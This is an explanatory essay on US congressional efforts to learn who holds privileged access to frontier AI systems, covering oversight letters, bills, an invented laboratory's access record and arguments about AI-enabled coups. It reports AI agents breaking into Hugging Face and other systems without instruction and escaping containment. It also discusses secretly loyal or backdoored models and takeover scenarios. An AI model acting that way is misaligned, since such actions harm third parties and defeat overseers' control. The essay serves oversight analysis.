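# Legislative demands for disclosure of who controls privileged access to frontier AI systems

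## What privileged access is and what a record of it would show

Unlike the public, a small number of people at AI companies and in government can copy the most capable AI systems, alter them, or run them with the safeguards off. Members of the United States Congress have started asking companies about these people. Whether a legislature can go further and require records that identify them depends partly on the law and partly on what the records would have to contain, because "access" covers several different abilities.

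On 29 April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks wrote to the chief executives of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about Chinese espionage. Axios, in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), noted that the senators were worried about insiders as well as hackers. The standard text of the letter appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). In one of its nine questions, the senators ask each company how many people have "direct or indirect privileged access" to its models' weights or to "weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed over the years. Elsewhere they ask how many Chinese nationals are in that group and which roles the company considers most sensitive, but they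 do not ask for names.

The senators wanted answers by 26 May (Axios gave the date as 20 May), but the companies do not seem to have replied publicly. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, presented the request as one about security practice, covering how each company detects spies, manages insider threats and warns the government. Banks wrote again on 7 October 2026, to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks wants the Pentagon to learn from AI developers which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access to those assets.

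The senators did not define "privileged access", "indirect" or "weight-adjacent" in their April question, so two companies could answer honestly but count different groups of people. One might count only the engineers whose login opens the storage that holds the weights, while another might count everyone who could get such a login by asking. A legislator could not compare the two figures.

### Models, weights and internal use

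A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software people use to run it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The developer sets the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly against huge quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model elsewhere, which is why Grassley and Banks liken stealing the weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint.

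Ordinary users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, with no access to the model's weights. Several layers separate them from the bare model. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse certain requests, filters may screen inputs and outputs, and the developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation.

Companies also use their own models, often well before the public can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which means making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The paper notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that very little public information exists about how companies run such systems or which safeguards they leave on. According to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*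 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after several incidents with unreleased models in the summer of 2026. In one of them, an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human instruction, and it took several days for anyone to identify the model as responsible.

### Letters, subpoenas and reporting statutes

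Grassley and Banks sent a letter. Any member of Congress can write one, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Reporters sometimes miss this. When the chairmen of two House committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about how it chooses AI models, they asked for records and for staff to appear, and some early headlines described the request as compulsory. ComplexDiscovery pointed out in *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* that the letter was not a subpoena and did not require DoorDash to provide either.

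A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over records. In Congress, committees hold the power to issue subpoenas. In 2026, House Democrats who wanted technology executives to testify under oath wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson. Gizmodo explained in *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* that Johnson could not issue the subpoenas himself. A letter from a committee chairman such as Grassley therefore hints at compulsion in a way that a letter from a member without a committee behind them does not.

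The third instrument is a reporting requirement, a statutory duty to give specified information to an agency or the legislature, either regularly or after specified events. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would, if enacted, require AI developers under contract to the Pentagon to report the theft of model weights or the poisoning of training data within 72 hours. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of both chambers. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered to the House defence bill the same month, is milder. It would have the Secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors and report to Congress on that guidance by July 2028.

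An access record shows which people or roles hold privileged access or control over that access, and since when. A letter or subpoena mostly obtains what a company already knows or has written down, but a statute can require the company to keep such a record if it doesn't already.

Records held by the government raise further obstacles. Some may be classified, meaning that the US government restricts access to them under an executive order or a statute because their release could harm national security. To read them, a person needs both a security clearance, which is an official finding that they may be trusted with information up to a given level, and a need to know, which means that their work requires the information. Even if the records are not classified, a President may claim executive privilege, a right to withhold certain information from Congress and the courts.

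### Six powers

Privileged access is the ability to do things with an AI system that ordinary users and most staff cannot. There are six such abilities, and different people often hold them.

The most serious misuse of privileged access is probably copying the model's weights, because nobody can reliably undo it. A person who can read the files can move them to another machine, and the developer's filters, logs and off switch then no longer work on the copy.

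The ability to change the weights or the training data is a separate kind of access. An engineer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) alters the weights directly, while a colleague who edits the training data alters them indirectly and may never open the weight files. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical rogue employee who tampers with data or evaluation metrics to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that persists from one model generation to the next and keeps each new system loyal to that employee. They report no instance of this. They also report that some organisations seem to let staff fine-tune base models into variants that are hard to track, so a useful record has to list which version of a model each person can reach.

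Some staff can use a model without its restrictions. Developers keep unreleased versions, which researchers call helpful-only models, that comply with every request, including harmful ones. Staff can use these models without machine learning skills and without copying any files, so a security system built to detect large file transfers would not flag this use.

Changing the standing instructions takes even less skill, since the system prompt is ordinary prose. Stix and colleagues cite a case at xAI, where Grok 3's system prompt at one point included an instruction to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Their evidence is a press report and apparent confirmation from an xAI engineer. Editing a public product's instructions can affect every user at once without changing the model's weights.

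Privileged access also includes the power to grant access to others. An administrator creates accounts and sets what each may do. Administrators can also lock colleagues out, and can often raise their own permissions unless the company requires a second person's approval. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes Terry Childs among its examples of insiders. Childs, a San Francisco network engineer whose access was entirely legitimate, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network.

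The last of the six is the ability to shut the system down. Legislators tend to regard this as a safeguard. Gillibrand's bill would require each high-consequence military use of AI to have a named decision-maker, or a chain of them, with "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. But whoever can shut a system down also has power over everyone who depends on it, and in a military operation that person may matter as much as the person who can copy the weights.

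Some of the six kinds of access include others. Someone who has copied the weights can retrain the model, remove its refusals and write any instructions for it on their own machines, but someone who can only edit the instructions gains none of the other kinds of access. A record with a single column headed "has access" would not show this difference. Gillibrand's bill makes a similar distinction for incident reports. It would require a contractor to state whether anyone had compromised the weights, the training data, the system prompts, the source code or the safety systems, each of which it lists by name.

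The six do not include knowledge of the technology. The April letter to the companies and Banks's October letter to the Pentagon both cite a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology. A person can steal such information without being able to copy, alter or switch off any model. A complete access record could therefore omit the engineer, so it would address only part of the senators' concern about espionage.

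### The definition in "AI Behind Closed Doors"

Stix and colleagues use the same phrase in a different sense, to mean an internal user group's "capability and permission to access an AI system" before the company releases it. They describe three possible groups: the whole company, perhaps with contractors; select teams chosen for expertise, clearance or seniority, along with some government partners and outside testers; and a handful of leaders, or in the most restrictive case the chief executive alone. A smaller group has fewer people who could misuse the system, but also fewer who would notice misuse. They are most uneasy about the leadership case, where strict non-disclosure terms could leave little or no meaningful oversight. One of the two dangers their paper concentrates on is a small group using such a system to accumulate power undetected.

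Their definition suits their topic, the period before release, but it has two drawbacks for a legislature that wants to know who the powerful insiders are. It stops at release, although an engineer who could copy the weights the day before can still copy them the day after. It also covers too many people, because in the whole-company case every employee with a login has privileged access. Counting only people who can do things most staff cannot gives a shorter list that stays meaningful after the product launches.

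The word "permission" in their definition is useful because, as Stix and colleagues observe, people also obtain access by accident or by force, such as when a hostile state breaks in. An access record lists the people the company has let in. It may help investigators rule people out after a break-in, but it will not list the intruder.

### Access, control, ownership and responsibility

Control over access is the authority to grant, change or withdraw other people's privileged access, whether or not the person with that authority has such access. It differs from an administrator's technical ability to make those changes in the software. Administrators usually make a change because somebody more senior has approved it, but they can also make one without approval, and a senior manager can approve one without knowing how to make it.

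Ownership is even less closely tied to access. Shareholders own the company, which owns the weights, but a shareholder has no login and, short of changing the board, no say over who gets one. Where public ownership records exist, a legislator could learn from them who profits from a frontier system, but very little about who can copy it.

Formal responsibility for safety is the easiest to mistake for access, because legislators already have ways of asking for it. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, and the notice would identify "the accountable human decision-makers and operators". This comes close to a list of names, but it would cover only the people who answer for a military use of the system. It would not include an engineer at the developer who can rewrite the model's weights, and the accountable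 official might be able to stop the operation but unable to examine the model. The Jackson amendment deals with access more directly, since the guidance would have to identify the kinds of role that need extra security and rank them by the sensitivity of their access. It would not list the people who fill those roles.

### An invented laboratory

A made-up example illustrates the differences. A laboratory has 3,000 staff and one frontier model. Of the staff, 43 hold at least one of the six powers. Two government testers, who examine the model for dangerous capabilities, and a technician at the cloud company that stores the weights also hold at least one. The head of security and the chief executive decide who gets access but hold no credentials. The access record for 1 September 2026, with individuals grouped by role, is as follows.

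| Role | People | Powers held | Control over others' access | Earliest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | 14 | Copy weights; change weights or training data | No | January 2026 |
| Storage engineers | 5 | Copy weights | No | January 2026 |
| Safety researchers | 11 | Use without restrictions | No | March 2026 |
| Product engineers | 4 | Change standing instructions | No | April 2026 |
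| Access administrators | 3 | Grant access | No (they carry out approvals) | January 2026 |
| On-call operators | 6 | Shut down, through one shared account | No | April 2026 |
| Government testers | 2 | Use without restrictions | No | May 2026 |
| Cloud company's technician | 1 | Copy weights; shut down | No | February 2026 |
| Head of security | 1 | None | Yes | January 2026 |
| Chief executive | 1 | None | Yes | January 2026 |

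The record covers 48 people, of whom 46 have privileged access and two control that access without having it themselves. If the laboratory had received the letter from Grassley and Banks, it could truthfully have given any of four figures. Twenty people can copy the weights directly. The three administrators could give themselves that ability, so a cautious lawyer might answer 23. The head of security and the chief executive could have someone give it to them, which makes 25. If the lawyer also decided that "weight-adjacent assets" include the unrestricted version of the model and its standing instructions, the answer would be 42. If the laboratory had let all its staff try the model before release, the count under the definition from Stix and colleagues would have been 3,000 employees, plus the outsiders.

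In the same example, four investment funds hold all the laboratory's shares. A head of safety signs the risk assessment before each release but can neither log in to the weights nor approve anyone else's login. A legislature that asked who owns the laboratory would get the names of the four funds, and one that asked who is responsible for safety would get the name of the head of safety. None of those names would be among the 48. At real companies the groups can overlap, since founders often hold shares, sit on the board and keep a login from the early days, but a legislator could not assume that they do.

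The record's usefulness depends on which columns the table includes. Without dates, nobody could use it to work out who was able to alter the model in a given month. If it listed roles but not the people who held them, it could not show that one engineer had moved from training to storage and kept both sets of permissions. Whether a legislature should see names or only roles is a separate question, and either choice has drawbacks.

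### Hard cases

The chief executive in the example cannot copy any files but can tell an engineer to copy the weights onto a drive, and the engineer may well comply. If the ability to give that order counted as privileged access, every manager above an engineer would have it too, and the record would become a chart of the company's hierarchy. An order also differs from a credential because the engineer who receives it can refuse, hesitate or tell somebody. It is therefore better to list the chief executive under control over access, for the authority to approve and withdraw other people's permissions, and to leave the powers column empty. The empty column shows that the chief executive still needs somebody's cooperation, and a later entry there would show that this is no longer true.

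People outside the company can be in the same position. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time and had to disable both models. The Office of Senator Warner (2026), which published the same letter, says all users worldwide lost service. As far as the senators' account shows, no official at Commerce needed a login to do this. The officials had a form of control over access, limited in this instance to taking it away. Anthropic's own access record would not show which official decided to use it, and the Department's files would hold that information only if someone wrote it down.

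Shared accounts are a more ordinary problem. Many organisations keep an emergency account with wide permissions for when normal logins fail. In the invented laboratory, six on-call operators share one, so the 46 people with privileged access have 41 accounts among them. If the company builds its record by exporting a list of accounts, which is the easy way, the record will be five people short. The activity log will show that someone used the emergency account to switch the system off at two in the morning, but not who. A record of people has to list everyone who can retrieve the account's password, and the company has to note each retrieval.

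The laboratory may not know who the cloud technician is. Its contract may promise only that authorised personnel will maintain the servers, and the cloud company may rotate staff every month. If encryption prevents the technician from copying anything usable, the technician should be removed from the record, but that depends on who holds the keys, which a lawyer filling in the form may not know. If the duty to disclose fell only on the developer, the record would list "cloud provider, one person" with no way to check it. The word "contractor" could also be misread, because in the Jackson amendment and Gillibrand's bill it means the AI company, as a supplier to the Pentagon, and not the people the AI company hires.

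An AI agent, a model that uses tools and its own login to carry out tasks by itself, can also hold several of the six powers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models in government agencies now have authorised access much as human insiders do, while most insider-risk rules refer only to "a person". A record that lists only people would therefore need to add at least a line for each agent's credentials and the name of someone who can revoke them.

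## The argument for telling legislators who holds privileged access

The case for giving a legislature an access record rests on four claims.

1. A few people with privileged access to frontier AI systems could do great harm or gain power unlawfully.
2. Secrecy about who they are makes this easier.
3. Knowing who they are helps others to deter or detect it.
4. A legislature is a suitable body to tell.

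*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a small number of people could use AI to seize a state, comes closest to stating this argument in full. Anyone who rejects one of the four claims has a reason to reject the conclusion, and someone who accepts all of them could still decide that the record's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### What a few people could do

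In the modest version of the claim about harm, an engineer copies the weights for a foreign government or quietly rewrites the instructions of a product that millions of people use. Either could happen with the AI that companies already have. In the ambitious version, a handful of people use AI to take over a country.

Who should see the record of privileged access depends on who might misuse that access. If the worry is a dishonest engineer, the obvious people to tell are the engineer's employer and the police. A legislature has a stronger claim if the worry is the chief executive or the President, because the company's security staff answer to the chief executive and federal agencies answer to the President.

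Forethought's report assumes the existence of AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies three features of such systems that would make a coup more likely.

One risk is that AI systems could be loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer face that constraint. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under military pressure buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

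A system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. A chief executive might order the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build it into its successors, until the loyalty reached systems that an army buys. In 2025, Forethought considered this very difficult to do unnoticed, because it would have taken a lot of technical work in front of colleagues. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over the colleagues' jobs.

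The last feature, exclusive access, is the most relevant to an access record. A few people might be able to use far stronger AI than anyone else. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and access to narrow inside each company too. Executives could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored model, arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability, and their staff would find it hard to refuse. Exclusive access would also help bring about the other two features. For instance, a head of state could ask a private AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army.

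*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, sketches a similar case. A company executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next model, without oversight of how they use it. They start using it to gather power for themselves, either deliberately or by gradually drifting from some harmless purpose. Corporate abuses usually need intermediaries and leave a paper trail. Here the model does the intermediaries' work, including writing persuasive material and planning complicated schemes, so fewer people are in a position to object. The paper cites Forethought's report for the mechanics of the coup, so the two works should not count as independent support.

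This argument rests on reasoning and scenarios, since nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup. Forethought says that all three risk factors require AI much more advanced than existed in April 2025, when it wrote, and that the two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to adopt such systems. AI has improved a good deal since then, which makes the technical assumptions easier to accept but is not evidence of how executives or presidents would behave. History gives the argument some support, since Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But the people who led those coups could command or persuade soldiers, and the dispute is over whether AI could replace the soldiers.

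### What insiders have done so far

The incidents observed are much smaller in scale. The clearest cases come from xAI, whose chatbot Grok twice behaved oddly in 2025 after someone changed its standing instructions.

The February change was the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

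In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. In the rest of the statement, carried by IT-Online, xAI admitted that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's instructions.

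xAI disclosed less about the person in May than it had in February. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company did not say who was responsible. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that it did not explain how an unauthorised person could have had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. The promise to stop employees from editing the instructions without review suggests that an employee did it, but the company did not say so. Both accounts are xAI's own, and the public has no way to check whether one person or two were involved, how senior they were, or whether anyone had told them to do it.

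These incidents support the modest claim, because one person who could edit a page of ordinary prose changed what a public product told its users, and the safeguard that should have prevented this failed twice in three months. The incidents do little to support the ambitious claim, since the May problem lasted a few hours and the result was embarrassment for the chatbot's owner.

The two changes to Grok's instructions also cast doubt on the idea that outsiders need names. Users caught both by reading Grok's answers, without knowing who at xAI could make such changes. xAI responded by publishing the instructions, which may do more to expose the next change than a list of the engineers who can make it. But this only works for a product that the public uses. If someone had altered the instructions of a model that xAI kept for its own staff, no outside user would have seen its answers.

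In a later dispute about insiders, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, two of whom had worked on the investigation into how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* quotes a spokesperson who said they had violated policies on "information-access and handling", and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers reject this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who calls the firing "pretextual" and says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) describes the public letter that the three then published, which OpenAI answered with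 an internal memo and a public statement. Even if OpenAI is right on every point, the dispute concerns confidential information leaving the company, and nobody has accused the researchers of using an AI system for their own ends.

In the most serious events of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, including a system belonging to Services Australia, without anyone directing them to. A legislator could have used a list of people with privileged access to find out whom to question afterwards, but the list would not have included the attackers, which were AI agents.

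Companies have little reason to publicise misuse by their own staff, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, and no evidence that it is common. For now, a legislator who wants to act on the ambitious claim has to rely on the reasoning behind it.

### Whether secrecy makes misuse easier

The claim about secrecy is more convincing if it refers to what power a particular person has, not just who that person is. Chief executives of AI companies and presidents are famous, so if they are the people to worry about, secrecy about their identity can't be what makes them dangerous. But outsiders do not know what these people can do with the systems in their charge, such as whether the chief executive now has a login to the unrestricted model or whether anyone reviews what the chief executive asks it. The claim applies in full to the "few trusted researchers" in the scenario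 from Stix and colleagues, since the public may never have heard of them.

Forethought is more concerned with secrecy about how capable the systems are than about who has privileged access to them. It noted in 2025 that companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do, so a small group could have much stronger AI than anyone else realised.

Stix and colleagues explain why outsiders might miss faster progress inside an AI company. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If the company's own AI then raised this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the time *t*, in years, needed to make a year's progress at the old rate would be given by 9^*t* = 3, or six months. Because the gains come from software, the company would not need to build a new data centre that outsiders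 could notice. If anything like this happened, an access record filed once a year could be out of date before anyone read it.

Keeping the names secret shields dishonest insiders from scrutiny, but it also makes honest insiders harder to bribe or threaten. A foreign intelligence service that wants a copy of the weights has to find someone who can make one, and a list of those people would make that easier. This is a good reason not to publish the list, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a few officials who can keep it secure.

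### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the broadest case against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies at the time typically kept a new capability to themselves for three to nine months, and predicts that the first to build AGI would try to hide it for longer while using it to build a stronger system.

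In that period, Kokotajlo argues, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for determining whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks this group would most likely trust a system that did not have the goals its makers intended. Even if the system worked as intended, the group would hold unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government. He adds that its members might be tempted into lesser abuses, such as asking the system how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had already made.

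His explanation for the White House's involvement matters for deciding who should receive an access record. A company that didn't tell the President about a project would risk an employee revealing it and the President shutting it down. If the President already knew and approved, he would regard that employee as a traitor. Company leaders therefore have a motive to tell the executive branch, even if their intentions are bad. If this explanation is right, the public should take little assurance from some officials knowing about a project.

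An obvious objection to openness is that it speeds up rivals. If a company announced a breakthrough, its competitors, including those in China, would race harder, and the winner might be whoever took the fewest precautions. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he came to think that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out whatever the American public knew. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which he says stayed secret from Congress but not from Stalin.

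His answer depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave, and he says he is not confident in it. One historical example can't establish it either. The Soviet spies' success shows that secrecy failed against one adversary, but not how much an announcement would have helped others. If rivals could work harder, publishing a company's latest results could well prompt them to do so.

The objection has much less force against an access record. A competitor who learned that 20 people at a laboratory could copy its weights would be no closer to building the model. It might try to hire some of them, which would be a commercial nuisance but would not start an arms race. Kokotajlo does not ask for names. His proposals include public reports on what internal models can do, a published argument for why they are safe, and monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers. He would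 still keep the weights out of terrorists' hands, so his position is a compromise between a secret project and a fully open one. He comes closest to the subject of access records when he lists "who is doing what with the models" among the things a secret project would have to decide whether to track.

### What a name can show

The strongest objection to collecting names is that they show who could act, not what anyone did. The invented laboratory's record listed 46 people with privileged access, and presumably nearly all of them were doing their jobs. A legislator could read all of it without finding evidence of misconduct. Worse, collecting the names puts all 46 under suspicion even though perhaps one of them, or none, has done anything wrong.

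Usage logs show what each account did, so they are much better evidence of conduct than the access record. But a logged action can be traced to a person only if somebody knows who was using the account. Suppose that someone at the invented laboratory rewrote its product's standing instructions at three in the morning, as happened at xAI, and kept the change out of the log. The access record would show that four product engineers could make such a change and that three administrators could have given themselves permission to make it. An investigator would start with seven people instead of 3,000. If the log had included the change, it would have shown which account made it, and the access record would have linked that account to one person, or to six if it was the shared emergency account.

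So the reply to the objection is right that nobody can attribute conduct without knowing who had access, but this only shows that somebody needs the record. Ordinarily the company can fill that role, since it already has the logs and can investigate by itself. Giving the legislature a copy in advance makes a difference if the company can't be trusted to investigate, because the suspect runs it or can alter its files. An executive could have an entry deleted from the company's list after the fact, but not from a copy that Congress already held.

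The same applies to deterrence. Disclosure to legislators would add little for an engineer who knows that the employer logs every action, but it might deter a chief executive from taking unmonitored access to the strongest model, if the record would show it. Forethought argues that many people who would seize power given an easy chance would not go looking for one, so measures that keep them from drifting into such a position could prevent most attempts. An access record could help because somebody would have to write down that the chief executive had acquired the access, and somebody else could then ask why. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, and such a leader could also keep the access out of the record.

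Repeated disclosures may be more useful than a single list because they show how access changes. If 20 people could copy a laboratory's weights in September and only three could a year later, the change might reflect better security, or it might be the beginning of the exclusive access that Forethought describes. A legislator couldn't tell which from the numbers but would know to ask. Roles and head counts would be nearly enough for this purpose, but with names, legislators could also see if all three people report to the same person, or if one of them also works for the White House.

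A record of who holds privileged access is much less useful against secret loyalties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. A staff list would not have helped any of them find the goal, but it would help an auditor who had already found it work out who could have planted it.

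Forethought's own advice reflects these limits, since it never suggests that disclosing identity would be enough alone. It asks AI companies to share who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, especially in military work and AI research. Trusted outsiders would receive this information, and the public would receive a redacted version. Independent auditors would need enough access to check that the information was accurate and the redactions fair. Forethought also wants companies to disclose their models' capabilities, the rules they train the models to follow, and their safeguards against a coup.

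### Why tell a legislature

Forethought names several recipients of the disclosure: a significant number of the company's employees, executive branch officials, expert bodies, and legislators, who should include "multiple people from all major parties". The argument for including legislators is that they are outside both the company and the executive branch.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that being outside the executive matters because federal agencies have every reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but no such reason to check whether it favours the administration. Companies depend on the administration for contracts, export licences and antitrust leniency, so a company may guess what the President wants without anyone asking. The Foundation cites the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about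 the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

The Foundation proposes that Congress create its own evaluator to test the models that government uses, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It does not propose a list of people with privileged access, but its reasoning about incentives applies to such a list too. An administration that had arranged for a model to favour it would be unlikely to volunteer the names of the people who did it.

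The most serious objection to telling Congress is that the names could leak, because members have staff who talk to reporters. A company can change a leaked password, but it can't undo the exposure of its engineers' names. Kokotajlo's argument that China would know anyway is about capabilities and safety plans, and it is less convincing for the identity of one storage engineer. The risk grows with every person who sees the list, so the best protection against leaks is to tell very few legislators.

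The best protection against partisanship is to tell more legislators. A committee chair from the President's party might receive a worrying record and do nothing, while a hostile chair might use it to summon engineers whose politics he disliked. Giving the record to both parties makes it harder for either to bury, but doesn't prevent harassment. The press named the researchers OpenAI dismissed before the company had confirmed their names, and engineers on a congressional list could expect the same treatment.

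Lack of expertise is a more manageable problem. A member of Congress needs less technical knowledge to read a table of names and powers than to judge whether a model is safe. Someone would still need to recognize that "copy weights" is a more serious power than "change standing instructions", and that the administrators can promote themselves. Staff at an office like the one the Foundation proposes could do that for members, and fewer politicians would then need to see the names.

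Outside evaluators already have the expertise, and OpenAI has let two organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to expand such access, but OpenAI can withdraw it. Balesni has said he fears the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, though OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation. The dismissed researchers also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. If legislators had a legal right to the record, they would not have to rely on a company's permission or on employees willing to risk their jobs.

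One reader who replied to Kokotajlo's post argued that if developers tell the President about a system of overwhelming power, that power passes to the President, and there may be no institution that can be trusted with it. This is a fair warning about handing over control. Giving legislators a record of who has access transfers much less power, because knowing which engineers can copy the weights doesn't enable a senator to do so.

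The warning does apply if the President's party also controls both chambers. A record sent only to committee chairs would then reach only the President's allies, and the executive would face no more scrutiny than before. The argument for telling a legislature is therefore an argument for telling members of the opposition, which increases the risk of leaks.

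## Demanding records from AI companies in an investigation

Members of the opposition have the best reason to want an access record, but in the United States Congress they have the least power to get one, because the majority party in each chamber runs the committees that issue subpoenas. Throughout 2026 Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats take over both chambers and the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027. AI companies could ignore Democrats' questions in 2026, but they may soon face subpoenas for the same information.

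### Letters without a committee behind them

The Supreme Court treats the power to investigate as part of each chamber's power to legislate. The chambers delegate it to committees, which act by vote or through their chairs. A ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, has some staff but neither chairs the committee nor controls a majority of its votes. A letter from a ranking member therefore cannot compel a company to produce records.

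Democrats sent several such letters to OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent the longest on 10 August (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They asked 23 questions, mostly about what the models had done and when the company noticed. They also asked who had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for grading how dangerous a model is. Another question covered whether the models were helpful-only versions, and which tools, credentials and network permissions OpenAI had given them that a public model would not have. The members therefore asked only about the privileged access that the AI agents held, and not about which employees could grant it.

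OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine unanswered questions, including who had classified the models. He also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. He set a new deadline of 15 September, which had no more legal force than the previous one.

Casar, Ramirez and other House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to get chief executives under oath, but only by working with "the committees of jurisdiction" to schedule hearings. They were relying on party politics, since committee chairs tend to listen to the Speaker.

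Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven questions on 9 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He also asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see when they examined the attack, and which recommendations from the board's Safety and Security Committee the company had rejected. His questions concern incidents and oversight, and he did not ask for the names of staff with access to the models.

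According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. Those agencies belong to the executive branch, so the request would not have given Congress any records. The article mentions no request for names or roles, and OpenAI answered only with a general statement that it had investigated the attack and published a detailed report.

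Representative Ro Khanna, who signed Casar's letter, also wrote to five companies about the theft of model weights. Theft relates much more closely to records of who has access, because only someone who can reach the weights can steal them. But Khanna could not compel an answer either.

### Requests from a chair

A company can ignore a committee chair's letter too, at the risk of a subpoena. If it does reply, a federal statute makes it a crime to lie knowingly about something material in an investigation that a committee has authorised. The statute probably doesn't cover a reply to a member who is acting alone.

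Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Altman on 9 September as chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he requested answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with documents about the attack and OpenAI's internal policies. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* adds that he asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind company leaders' decisions. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) gives a similar account.

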